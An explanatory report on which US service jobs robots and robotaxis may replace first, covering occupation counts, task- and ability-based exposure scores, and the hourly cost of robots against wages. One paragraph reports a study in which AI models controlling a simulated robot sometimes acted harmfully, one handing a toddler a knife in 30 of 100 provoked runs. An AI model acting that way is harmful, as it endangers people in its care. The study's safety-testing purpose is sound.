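# Which service jobs robots and autonomous vehicles will replace first, and what the evidence says about the order

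## The jobs, the machines and what counts as replacement

Service robots are machines that sense their surroundings, act without a person at the controls, and do work that people otherwise do for customers, such as driving passengers, bringing meals, watching buildings and cleaning rooms. Autonomous vehicles are service robots that drive on roads. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly behind fences and on parts that arrive in the same position every time. The newer machines work on streets and pavements and in lobbies, where nobody has arranged the surroundings for them.

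Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots, security robots and general-purpose robots matter most for service work in the United States. They affect different occupations and are arriving at different speeds, so there is no single answer to when robots will take service jobs. Public discussion also tends to treat what a machine can do, what companies use it for, and what has happened to the workers as the same thing. For example, a video of a robot folding a towel is evidence of what the robot can do, but not of whether companies use it or how workers have been affected.

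### Four kinds of machine

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. Cameras, radar and, in most designs, laser scanners feed software that tracks whatever is moving nearby, predicts where it will go and steers accordingly. The car can drive itself only within its operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and hours that its maker designed it for and regulators have cleared. Depot workers still clean, charge and repair the cars, and field crews fetch the ones that get stuck. Staff at screens give remote assistance by telling the software, for example, whether a lane is closed, but the car continues to drive itself. Robotaxis could replace taxi and ride-hail drivers first, and then shuttle drivers and chauffeurs.

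Sidewalk delivery robots are wheeled boxes, many about the size of a picnic cooler, that carry restaurant meals or groceries short distances at roughly walking pace. They automate navigation, which means moving through a space to a destination without collisions. A restaurant worker still loads the bag, and the customer collects it at the kerb. Remote staff oversee several robots at a time and may switch to teleoperation, which is direct control from a distance, at an awkward crossing. The robots compete with couriers who use bicycles, scooters and cars, but only for short trips along passable pavements.

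Security robots are sets of sensors on wheels or four legs. They patrol a car park, warehouse or office campus, record video, and alert a control room when their software detects something unusual. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* lists patrolling, monitoring alarms and cameras, responding to emergencies, deterring crime, controlling who enters and writing reports among a guard's duties. The robot does the patrolling and much of the monitoring, and its recordings make reports easier to write. It may also deter some people from committing crimes. A person still has to respond in an emergency, such as a burst pipe or a break-in.

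General-purpose robots, humanoid or not, are designed to learn many physical tasks, while a purpose-built robot, such as a floor scrubber, does one. Learning many tasks requires manipulation (grasping, moving and using objects), which robotaxis, sidewalk robots and patrol robots mostly avoid. Developers commonly train general-purpose robots on recordings of people doing a task, often by teleoperating the robot. They then hope for transfer, the ability to do the task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. People still choose and set up the work, and step in when the robot drops something or stalls. The jobs in question are those of janitors, hotel cleaners, cooks, waiters and care aides, and purpose-built machines are an alternative for parts of the same work.

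### How many people do this work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest official count by occupation. It covers only employees, as of May 2025.

| Occupation | Employees | Median hourly pay | Main machine |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Taxi drivers, including ride-hail | 41,050 | $20.24 | Robotaxi |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 248,530 | $17.93 | Robotaxi |
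| Couriers and messengers | 68,640 | $18.85 | Sidewalk robot |
| Security guards | 1,283,470 | $18.28 | Security robot |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2,209,760 | $17.71 | Purpose-built, general-purpose |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 860,670 | $17.07 | General-purpose |
| Cooks | 2,651,090 | $17.62 | Purpose-built, general-purpose |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,270,910 | $16.94 | Purpose-built, general-purpose |
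| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $17.21 | General-purpose |

The rows add up to about 13.9 million people, or 9 percent of all US employees. Drivers, couriers and guards, whose robot replacements mainly have to move around and watch, make up only 12 percent of that total. The other 88 percent clean, cook, serve or care for people, which requires handling things, apart from tasks like scrubbing a floor or carrying a tray. Every median wage in the table is also well below the $24.51 for all occupations, and a machine that saves an employer an hour of work at $17 has to be a good deal cheaper than one that saves an hour at $40.

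Some of the categories match the jobs only loosely. Housekeeping cleaners, for example, work in hospitals as well as hotels. The survey also leaves out private households, so it doesn't count cleaners or care aides hired directly by families.

The larger gap concerns people who work through apps. The bureau gets its figures by asking employers about their staff, but a ride-hail driver or food courier is usually, in law, an independent contractor with no employer to ask. This matters little for guards or janitors, but it leaves out most taxi drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*, which includes the self-employed, reports 204,200 taxi-driver jobs in 2025, about five times the figure in the table, and 86 percent of those drivers are self-employed. (The remaining 14 percent comes to about 28,600 employees, against 41,050 in the employer survey,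 so the official figures don't match exactly.) The employer survey also doesn't collect the pay of the self-employed. The $20.24 in the table is therefore the pay of employed taxi drivers, and is a poor guide to the earnings of a ride-hail driver who buys the fuel and maintains the car.

Even 204,200 may be too low. Official household surveys generally classify people by the job that takes most of their hours, so an office clerk who drives on Friday nights counts as a clerk. The apps' own totals tend to be too high, because they can include anyone who completed a trip in the period.

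Employment counts for couriers are less reliable. FRED's *Employed full time*, a St. Louis Federal Reserve series based on the government's household survey, shows 537,000 full-time couriers in 2025, nearly eight times the 68,640 in the employer survey. Both counts exclude people who report being self-employed, so reported self-employment cannot explain the difference. Job labels probably explain some of it, because someone who tells an interviewer that he is a courier may be on his employer's books as a light truck driver (983,300 employees) or a driver/sales worker (409,180), a category that includes restaurant delivery. The household figure also fell by 83,000 in 2024 and rose by 73,000 in 2025, and each change was larger than the whole occupation as employers report it. Changes of that size would hide the effect of a few thousand sidewalk robots.

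### What a ride-hail driver does besides driving

A job is made up of many tasks, and a machine rarely takes over all of them. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 by the economics team at the AI company Anthropic, divides jobs into tasks in this way. AI can leave a task unchanged, help a worker do it, automate it, or create a new one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) says that technology may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing the overall demand for it.

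On an evening trip to an airport, a driver finds the passenger outside a restaurant, lifts two suitcases into the boot, drives for 25 minutes, hears a complaint about the route, lifts the suitcases out and wipes down the back seat. At the end of the shift, the driver charges the car.

A robotaxi does the driving, which is by far the largest part of the trip, with only an occasional minute of remote human assistance. Ride-hail apps had already taken over most of the fare collection and mileage recording that the bureau also lists among a driver's duties.

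Ride-hail drivers clean and charge their cars when no passenger is paying. In a robotaxi fleet, a depot worker does this, usually for an hourly wage. Official statistics would probably count this worker as a cleaner of vehicles and equipment, an occupation with 380,430 employees and median pay of $17.23 an hour, so part of the driver's work moves from one row of the table to another with lower pay. Complaints about the route go to a support agent, who talks to the passenger through the car's speakers or the app. If a passenger falls asleep and will not get out, a field crew or the police have to deal with it.

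Finding the passenger involves getting to the pick-up point and then reaching the person. Software directs a robotaxi to the pick-up point, as it already directs human drivers. A human driver can also spot somebody waving from the wrong side of the road and pull round to them. A robotaxi stops where its software finds a suitable place, and the passenger walks to it, doing a small part of the driver's job unpaid.

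When a robotaxi replaces a driver, the company stops handling luggage and passengers lift their own suitcases. Most will hardly notice, but people who cannot lift a case, or who need a driver to operate a wheelchair lift, lose the help that made the trip possible. They will still need a person, and they are not a small market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs to come largely from older adults travelling to medical appointments and from people with disabilities. A robotaxi can therefore remove nearly all the working hours from an airport run but far fewer from a trip to a dialysis clinic, although the driving is much the same.

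### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Robots are replacing janitors" can describe quite different events. Suppose ten janitors each work eight hours a night in an office tower, and their employer, a cleaning contractor, buys floor scrubbers that take over one hour of work from each shift.

The contractor may keep all ten janitors on full shifts and have them spend the spare hour on the washrooms. The machine has then automated a task, and hours and pay are unchanged. If the contractor instead cuts every shift to seven hours, all ten janitors keep their jobs, but the jobs are reduced and each pays an eighth less. If the contractor works out that the remaining 70 hours fill fewer than nine full shifts and dismisses one janitor, a job is lost. The scrubbers do the same work in all three cases. The outcome depends on the contractor's decision, which in turn depends on things like the cleaning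 contract, the union, and how hard it is to find janitors.

A reduced job looks different for app workers because they have no shifts to cut. If robotaxis take a tenth of a city's trips, drivers wait longer between fares and earn less per hour logged in, but no employer records the change.

In the remaining outcome, machines do new work that would otherwise have gone to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that taxi-driver jobs will rise from 204,200 in 2025 to 227,700 in 2035, with ride-hailing behind much of the increase. If robotaxis absorbed exactly that growth, the number of jobs would be the same in 2035 as in 2025. No driver would have lost a job, but there would be 23,500 fewer jobs than projected. Payroll records would not show this loss. Measuring it requires an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without the machines. The projection is a shaky basis for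 that estimate because the bureau describes it as a scenario in which technology advances at its historical pace, not as a forecast.

Displacement, in the strict sense, is a measured loss of jobs, hours or pay among workers because machines do their tasks. Automating a task without reducing jobs, hours or pay does not count. Neither does missing growth, meaning jobs that are never created, though this matters a great deal to the people who would have had those jobs. The line between lost jobs and missing growth is not always sharp, because people leave these occupations all the time. Taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs hold 455,700 jobs, and the bureau expects about 55,900 openings a year, many of them to replace people who have left for other work or retired. A company that stops filling such openings can shrink its workforce quickly without dismissing anyone.

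### Capability, cost and permission

A machine can replace a worker only when it meets all three of the following conditions in the same place and during the same hours. The first is capability, which means it can do the tasks reliably and fast enough where the work happens. The second is cost parity, which means it does a unit of work for the same total cost as a worker, including the cost of the people who clean, repair and supervise it. The third is permission, which means laws and permits allow it to operate and organised opposition has not blocked it.

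Robots can do many physical tasks that they cannot yet do at a competitive cost. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, and those tasks make up 34 percent of all working hours. They are cost-competitive for 0.3 percent of job tasks. For example, the Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports from the same study that a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but that automating the tasks around the weld as well (moving large parts, climbing ladders, checking quality) would cost about five times as much as a worker. Packing, where robots can do 97 percent of the work, is among the few jobs in which they compete on cost.

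Regulation can prevent replacement even when a machine is capable and cheap enough. A robotaxi that drives safely and cheaply in one city cannot replace drivers in another if the state there requires a licensed human in the vehicle. For general repair work, the obstacle is capability. A robot that mends dishwashers may not need a permit, but Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs that present-day robots can do little of even in highly controlled environments, so the robot's price hardly matters yet.

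Anthropic names customers' preferences as a further barrier, and these fit best under cost. If diners will pay more to have a waiter, a restaurant that replaces the waiter with a robot loses that extra revenue on top of paying for the robot.

Passing all three tests makes replacement possible but does not determine when it will happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics interprets the historical record as showing gradual change, because employers and workers need time to work out how to use a new technology. It also acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

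## Scoring jobs by what robots can do

Capability is the natural first test, because a lower price or a permit doesn't help a machine that cannot do the work. To compare hundreds of jobs at once, researchers give each one an exposure score. The score measures either the share of a job's tasks that robots could do or how closely the abilities the job requires match what robots do. Neither measure is a forecast of job loss.

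Both kinds of score start from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation requires. A hotel housekeeper's tasks include dusting furniture and restocking towels, which require abilities such as manual dexterity and the stamina to bend and lift all day. A task-based score depends on whether robots have demonstrated those tasks. An ability-based score depends on how much a robot's capabilities, such as grasping or finding its way, overlap with the abilities the housekeeper uses. The task-based score is closer to what robots can do today, while the ability-based score is closer to what they could do if current research succeeds.

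### Rating tasks one by one

Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff produced the task-based score in Anthropic's study of robots. They define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. This includes a robotaxi or a warehouse arm with a camera, but not a machine that a person steers remotely. According to the Korean journalist 진 in *당신의 몸값, AI 로봇보다 쌉니까?* (2026), they had Anthropic's language model, Claude, review about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations.

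Each physical task falls on one of four levels. Robots cannot do tasks on the lowest level at all. They can do second-level tasks only in a place designed around them, such as an assembly line. They can do third-level tasks in a reasonably orderly workplace, such as a warehouse, and fourth-level tasks in unpredictable surroundings, such as public roads.

The study's three-quarters figure applies only to physical work. According to 최, physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working time, and robots can do 74 percent of that in at least one kind of setting. That is 34 percent of all working time, the study's other headline figure. A further 12 percent is physical work that robots cannot do in any setting, and the other 54 percent is not physical.

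Even the 34 percent is generous, because Anthropic says it applies mostly in limited settings. If "mostly" means more than half, the work that robots can do in unstructured settings comes to less than 17 percent of all working time, and possibly far less. This matters for service jobs because most of them take place in unstructured settings. A robot that can wipe a bare table in a fixed position counts toward the 74 percent, but a café has little use for it until it can work around coats, phones and half-finished drinks.

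The same source also reports that missing skills, chiefly fine handling such as untangling wires or working dye into hair, hold back 70 percent of physical work. If that figure is right, this work must overlap heavily with the 74 percent, so robots can do at least two-fifths of physical work somewhere but not well enough for general use.

To score a whole occupation, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff average its task ratings on a scale from 0 to 3, giving more weight to tasks that take more time. Taxi drivers score 2.2, and nine of the ten highest-scoring occupations are driving jobs. But jobs with the same score can differ in how much of the work robots could take over. Suppose that the four levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3. A job scores 2.2 if robots can do 80 percent of it in orderly workplaces and the other 20 percent anywhere, but also if they can do 73 percent of it anywhere and the rest not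 at all. An employer could automate all of the first job by making the workplace orderly, while the second would still need a person for more than a quarter of the hours. Taxi driving is probably more like the second, since the car can drive itself on a public road but cannot lift a suitcase.

Warehouse jobs also score highly, and a packing station is much easier to adapt for a machine than a street is. Nursing and general repair score low because robots can do little of either in any setting.

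Anthropic also considered robots and language models together and found that one or the other could do about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. The rest are highly interpersonal or require physical skills that robots lack. Much of a care aide's work fits both descriptions. For example, helping a frail man out of the bath takes strength, a careful grip and his trust.

### Matching abilities

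In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used a language model to condense 78 academic, industry and standards documents into a list of 16 robot capabilities, including grasping and handling, ground-based movement, route planning, touch sensing and physical assistance to people. They then compared each capability with each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, which range from manual dexterity to written comprehension, for a total of 832 pairs.

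A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how directly each capability engages each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated every pair 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Sartor and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings and divided by four to give each pair a value between 0 and 1. An ability's relatedness to robotics is the sum of its values across the 16 capabilities, so it can range from 0 to 16.

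Manual dexterity, for example, has a relatedness of 7.00. The four manipulation capabilities contribute 1.00 each, physical assistance contributes 0.97, and the other eleven capabilities contribute the rest. Spatial orientation (knowing where you are in relation to the things around you) has the highest value, 11.75. Speech clarity has a value of 1.25, and written expression 0.31.

An occupation's raw score is the weighted average of these values:

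**raw score = sum of (relatedness × weight) ÷ sum of weights**

O*NET rates the importance of each ability in an occupation on a scale up to 5, and the level of it that the job requires on a scale up to 7. The ability's weight is its importance divided by 5, multiplied by its level divided by 7. An ability with an importance of 4 and a level of 4.4 therefore has a weight of about 0.5.

Imagine a job that needs only two abilities, spatial orientation with a weight of 0.5 and speech clarity with a weight of 0.1. Its raw score is (11.75 × 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.1) ÷ 0.6, or 10.0. With the weights reversed, the score drops to 3.0. The first job is a crude version of driving and the second a crude version of answering telephones. (Telemarketers do in fact rank 772nd of the 774 occupations in the study.)

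Finally, Sartor and colleagues rescale the raw scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average. Their average scores for the main families of service jobs, from a comparison of 682 occupations, are as follows.

| Job family | Average exposure | Service jobs in the family |
|---|---:|---|
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | Taxi, shuttle and delivery drivers |
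| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | Janitors, housekeeping cleaners |
| Protective service | 0.34 | Security guards |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | Cooks, waiters |
| Healthcare support | about 0 | Care aides |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | Hairdressers, childcare workers |

Construction has the highest average of all 22 families, at 1.12, and education the lowest, at −1.45.

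The order looks plausible, with drivers at the top and carers near the bottom, but the average for a job family can be a poor guide to a single job. Janitors are in the same family as tree trimmers, who are among the 20 most exposed occupations in the study, and security guards are in the same family as police officers and firefighters.

Couriers and messengers are not in the table because the official classification puts them under office and administrative support. That family's average of −0.69 mostly reflects clerks. When Sartor and colleagues scored industries instead, courier and express delivery services ranked 15th out of 250. The industry score also covers drivers and parcel handlers at delivery companies, so it is probably too high for a bicycle courier, but still a better starting point than the clerks' average.

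The score of about 0 for care is even weaker evidence about home health and personal care aides, the largest service occupation in the country. The employer survey counts 4.3 million of these aides, but the entire healthcare-support family in this comparison has only 2.1 million workers, so it cannot include them all. It may include none, because the comparison drops occupations whose official codes have changed.

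### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Exposure scores existed before these two. Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2017) estimated a probability of computerisation for US occupations. This covers both software and machines, so a bookkeeper and a driver could both score high for unrelated reasons. Readers can also easily mistake a probability for a forecast. Webb's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the labor market* (2019) separated robots from software by measuring how much the wording of robot patents overlapped with O*NET's task descriptions. The patents mostly described the industrial robots of past decades, which repeat programmed movements in factories. Webb's scores also use occupations from the 1990 census, which predates ride-hailing.

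These researchers' rankings are surprisingly similar, given how differently they worked. Sartor and colleagues compared them using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 332 occupations that all the measures cover, their ranking correlates at 0.79 with Webb's and 0.77 with Anthropic's, and Webb's correlates at 0.70 with Anthropic's. Across all 774 occupations, the correlation between Sartor and colleagues' ranking and Anthropic's is 0.78.

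Much of this agreement comes from separating physical jobs from mental ones, so it is weaker independent confirmation than it looks. In an appendix, Sartor and colleagues set aside their 16 capabilities and gave each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement-control abilities a score of one and every other ability zero. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with the full version, so the split between physical and mental work accounts for most of the ranking. That split helps distinguish a roofer from a lawyer, but it's much less useful for predicting whether drivers will be replaced before cleaners, because both do physical work.

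Including the 16 capabilities mainly raises the scores of jobs that involve finding one's way. Spatial orientation and depth perception are closely related to robotics, while stamina and trunk strength are only weakly related. Airline pilots therefore rank higher than they would on physical abilities alone, and dancers and fitness trainers rank lower. The same adjustment should raise drivers relative to, say, housekeepers, who need stamina more than a sense of direction.

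The two 2026 rankings differ most on jobs that require physical ability but that no robot has been shown to do. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high with Sartor and colleagues and near zero with Anthropic. In their ability-based method, Sartor and colleagues assume that robots have the steady hand and precise fingers that dentistry needs. Anthropic counts a task only after somebody has demonstrated it. The pattern is reversed for bank tellers and casino cashiers, presumably because machines already count and dispense money, although these jobs require mostly clerical abilities.

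The same difference affects service jobs, where Anthropic's highest scores go almost entirely to drivers. Sartor and colleagues' list of the 20 most exposed occupations includes truck and bus drivers but not taxi drivers. It also includes sewing machine operators, people who sew by hand, and, in 13th place, cleaners of vehicles and equipment. Robotaxi depots create vehicle-cleaning jobs, so some of the new jobs are themselves highly exposed on this measure, which doesn't require robots to be doing the work already.

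Anthropic's ranking is the better guide to which jobs robots will replace first, because it at least requires that robots have done the work. The ability-based ranking is more useful for spotting jobs that could move up quickly if robots got better at handling objects.

### Why handling things is the hard part

Machines have tended to master tasks that people find hard, such as calculation and chess, long before tasks that a small child does without thinking. This pattern, called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec, suggests that low-paid manual work may be hard to automate even though most people can learn it quickly.

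The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors rarely had to do calculus but faced physical challenges every day, so human brains are very good at using hands and bad at noticing how difficult that is. A housekeeper who pulls a fitted sheet over the corner of a mattress judges the tension by feel and shifts her grip when the cloth slips. She could not describe this in enough detail for a programmer to copy it.

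In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson announced the Humanoid Olympics, 15 manipulation tasks meant to stretch the best robots of the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Three involved opening doors, one was making a peanut butter sandwich from bread and a closed jar, and perhaps the hardest for a person was peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had demonstrated ten of them. Moravec's paradox explains why robots were slow to learn to handle objects, but it is not a reason to expect them to remain unable to do so.

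Manipulation, or handling objects, also accounts for much of the exposure of manual jobs. When Sartor and colleagues removed the manipulation capabilities from their score, the average occupation moved 11.6 percentile points up or down the ranking. Removing the navigation capabilities moved it only 2.1 points. Part of the gap arises because their list splits manipulation into four capabilities and navigation into two. When every area of robotics is weighted equally, removing manipulation moves the average occupation 17.5 points and removing navigation moves it 4.1, while the effect of removing locomotion (moving on legs, wheels or wings) rises to 16.9.

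The high score for building and grounds workers, which puts janitors and housekeepers above guards, is based on the assumption that robots can grasp, fold and scrub in ordinary rooms. A patrol robot needs far less of this ability. Given what robots can do now, there is a good case for ranking the patrolling part of a guard's job ahead of most of a housekeeper's.

### How much weight the scores can bear

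Both studies used language models to do the rating, so the scores may reflect the models' biases. Sartor and colleagues checked for this in three ways. The rankings of occupations were almost identical across the four roles, with correlations above 0.998. Scores from a different language model, Qwen3-14B, correlated moderately with the original scores for individual pairs (0.81) and almost perfectly for occupations (0.98). Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's.

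These results are weaker evidence for the scores than they seem. The near-perfect agreement on occupations is partly automatic, because every version uses the same O*NET profiles, which largely determine the ranking. The comparison with human ratings is the most informative of the three checks, but it is small. In it, people rated 82 percent of the pairs as more closely related than the model did.

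Sartor and colleagues conclude that their scores are valid only as a ranking. They cite Lyu and Thompson, who found that language models acting as judges tend to rank things correctly but give them inaccurate scores. Transport scores 1.01 and building maintenance 0.69, so transport ranks as more exposed, but the scores don't measure how much more exposed it is or what share of either kind of work robots could do.

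The same finding is a bigger problem for Anthropic, whose headline results are levels rather than rankings. If Claude was consistently too generous about what counts as doing a task, its ranking of occupations could still be right even though the 74 percent figure was much too high. If it was too strict, the figure would be too low. The claim that taxi drivers are more exposed than nurses is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much of the economy robots can do.

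Another weakness of the robot score is that it relies on demonstrations, and a company that demonstrates a robot chooses the room, the objects and which attempt to publish. For language models, Anthropic combines estimates of what the software could do with records of what people use it for. The reliance on demonstrations matters least for driving, since robotaxis already carry paying passengers on public roads. It matters most for household and hotel tasks, where a robot filmed making one bed may never have been tested on a different mattress.

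In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real home. The results still suggest caution about judging what a robot can do from a description of the task.

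Neither score includes reliability. Suppose cleaning a hotel room takes 30 steps and a robot gets each one right 98 times in 100. It will finish the room without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time (0.98^30). If a housekeeper has to come for every mistake, the hotel saves very little. At 99.9 percent per step, the robot would finish 97 percent of rooms without a mistake, and the hotel could reorganise its staff around it. Both robots would get the same score if it recorded only whether they can do each step. The research group Epoch AI assesses robots task by task on success rate, speed, cost and transfer for reasons like this, though its method covers selected tasks and cannot rank every occupation.

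The ability-based score also has a problem with steps that need several capabilities at once. It adds capabilities together, so strength in one can make up for the absence of another. When Sartor and colleagues removed touch sensing, the average occupation moved by only 0.4 percentile points, the smallest effect of any capability. Yet a care aide with no sense of touch would hurt someone she lifted from a bed, however good her eyesight and planning. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent this kind of dependence. This limitation probably makes care and personal service look more exposed than they are.

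The scores do still seem to measure something real, since Anthropic also finds that wages and employment fell more over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. But more exposed jobs tend to be badly paid, so an employer saves less on each hour that a robot takes over. In the data of Sartor and colleagues, average exposure falls from 0.23 in the lowest-paid twentieth of occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid.

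## Comparing the cost of a robot with the cost of a worker

The second test is cost parity. A janitor on the median wage earns $17.71 an hour, and the employer also pays payroll taxes, insurance and perhaps benefits. Assuming those add 30 percent, the janitor costs about $23 an hour. To pass the test, a robot has to do an hour's worth of the same cleaning for less than that.

Whether a robot costs less than a worker depends heavily on its utilisation as well as its price. Utilisation is the share of available hours in which the robot does paid work. The buyer has to spread the price over the paid hours in the robot's working life, so a robot that is used less costs more per hour of work.

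### Building up the cost of a robot hour

The calculation starts with the robot's hourly cost, then adjusts for how much work it does in that hour.

**robot hour = ((purchase + installation) ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours used per year + remote worker's hourly cost ÷ supervision ratio**

**equivalent of one human hour = robot hour ÷ robot's speed relative to a person**

The supervision ratio is the number of machines that one remote worker looks after.

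As an illustration, suppose a robot costs $100,000 installed, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year. That comes to $30,000 a year, however much the owner uses it. If it runs for 4,000 hours a year (two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, 50 weeks a year), it costs $7.50 an hour. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $3, for a total of $10.50. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it costs $21 to do what a person does in an hour.

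That just beats the $23 janitor. The same robot is a terrible buy for someone who can use it only 1,000 hours a year.

| Hours used per year | Purchase and upkeep, per hour | With supervision | Equivalent of one human hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | $3.75 | $6.75 | $13.50 |
| 4,000 | $7.50 | $10.50 | $21 |
| 2,000 | $15 | $18 | $36 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $33 | $66 |

The robot breaks even with the janitor at about 3,500 hours a year, or nearly ten hours a day with no days off.

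The top row understates the cost, because machines wear out from use as well as age. If this one lasts 20,000 running hours, it will wear out in two and a half years at 8,000 hours a year, and the equivalent human hour will cost $18.50 instead of $13.50. The formula also leaves out interest. Borrowing the purchase price at 8 percent and paying it off evenly over five years would add about $2 to the $21, making the robot no cheaper than the janitor.

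Assigning more robots to each supervisor lowers the cost sharply at first, then only slightly. With one supervisor per robot, the equivalent human hour costs $75 when the robot runs 4,000 hours a year, and it would be cheaper for the supervisor to do the cleaning. Going from one robot per supervisor to ten saves $54 per equivalent human hour, and going from ten to a hundred saves another $5.40.

### Why long, steady hours come first

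An employer can send a waiter home on a quiet afternoon and stop paying him, but a robot still costs money when it is idle. Robots therefore suit work that continues at much the same pace for most of the day, all year round. Examples include guarding a site day and night, which takes 8,760 hours a year, and scrubbing airport floors around the clock.

Hotel rooms are much less promising. If guests leave by 11 and new ones arrive from 3, housekeeping has about four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year. The illustrative robot would cost $47 for each human hour it replaced, even if it made beds well. Restaurants have a similar problem because demand peaks at lunch and dinner. A restaurant with enough robots for its busiest hour would leave most of them idle for the rest of the day. It makes more sense to buy robots for the steady work and hire people for the peaks, which would cut some workers'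 hours without eliminating the job.

A robot's low speed matters less when it has plenty of time. A scrubber that takes all night to clean an empty building costs only a little more, in supervision and wear, than one that finishes by midnight and then sits idle until the following evening.

The best economic argument for general-purpose robots is that they could work more hours by doing several jobs. A hotel robot that made beds at midday, folded laundry in the evening and vacuumed corridors at night might reach 4,000 hours, and its cost per human hour would fall from $47 to $21. But the hotel gets that saving only if the robot can do all three jobs tolerably well.

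### Whether a robot costs $2 or $35 an hour

Published estimates of the hourly cost of a robot differ by a factor of 17 or more. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) compares three estimates: $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments.

Much of the disagreement comes from which costs each estimate includes. Roland Berger's $2 covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance for robots in large-scale use, but not the purchase or lease of the machine. Chaddha and Minevich calculate that a $90,000 robot working 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour for the hardware and perhaps $12 with maintenance and other expenses, which is close to the middle figure. The highest estimates come from early deployments, in which robots stood idle much of the time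 and needed a lot of human supervision.

The illustrative robot's hourly cost depends on which expenses are counted and how the robot is used. At 4,000 hours a year, upkeep alone costs $2.50 an hour, and adding purchase and supervision brings the total to $10.50. If the robot works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, it costs $36 for each human hour it replaces. A figure that leaves out the purchase price, idle time or speed should not be compared with a wage. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which raises its own figure of $10 to $12 an hour to $20 to $24 for each human hour replaced.

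The most useful estimate comes from Agility Robotics, which makes and sells a humanoid robot called Digit for warehouses and factories. In a securities filing before a planned merger, the company estimated that its next robot will cost roughly $400,000 over a five-year life, or about $40 an hour if it works one shift and $20 if it works two. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30 an hour including taxes and benefits, so the robot becomes cheaper if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

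This break-even point holds only if one robot does the work of one person. If it takes two robots, each would have to work about 5,300 hours a year to break even, or more than 14 hours a day, every day. Compared with the janitor at $23 an hour, the break-even point would be about 7,000 hours, which leaves less than five hours a day for charging, repairs and idle time.

Everyone involved benefits if robots sell well. Agility needs investors, Roland Berger advises manufacturers, and JPMorgan earns fees when companies raise money. Chaddha runs the venture capital firm Mayfield, and the article recommends selling robot work by the job, a business model start-ups could adopt. These interests make the $2 figure suspect but Agility's $40 figure more credible, since Agility had no obvious motive to make its robot look expensive. The filing may still overestimate the robot's lifetime, since Digit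 robots had logged only a little over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as much as 32 people work in a year.

Others think cost has nearly stopped being a problem. RethinkX's *Aren't there uniquely human jobs that no machine could ever do* puts the cost of humanoids close to that of human workers across much of the world economy. That is hard to believe if Agility's robot has to work more than one shift a day to cost less than a $30-an-hour American worker, because most of the world's workers cost far less. The robotics newsletter post *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?* argues more convincingly that useful robots are rapidly getting cheaper and that the real barrier is making them reliable at many tasks. But an unreliable robot needs more supervision and gets less done, which raises the cost of its work.

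### Installation and lifetime

A robot's price is often only 25 to 45 percent of the total investment, according to the engineering reference site Engineers Edge. The rest goes to equipment such as conveyors and parts feeders, a gripper designed for the job, special fixtures, and software to make machines from different manufacturers work together. The software can cost much more than buyers expect. Altering the building is usually a small part of the cost.

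Standard Bots' *How much do robots cost*, a guide by a company that sells robots, gives similar proportions. An industrial arm costs $50,000 to $200,000 alone and $150,000 to $500,000 as a complete system. If the $100,000 in the example bought only the robot, and the robot were 25 to 45 percent of the total investment, the cost per equivalent human hour would be between $33 and $51 instead of $21.

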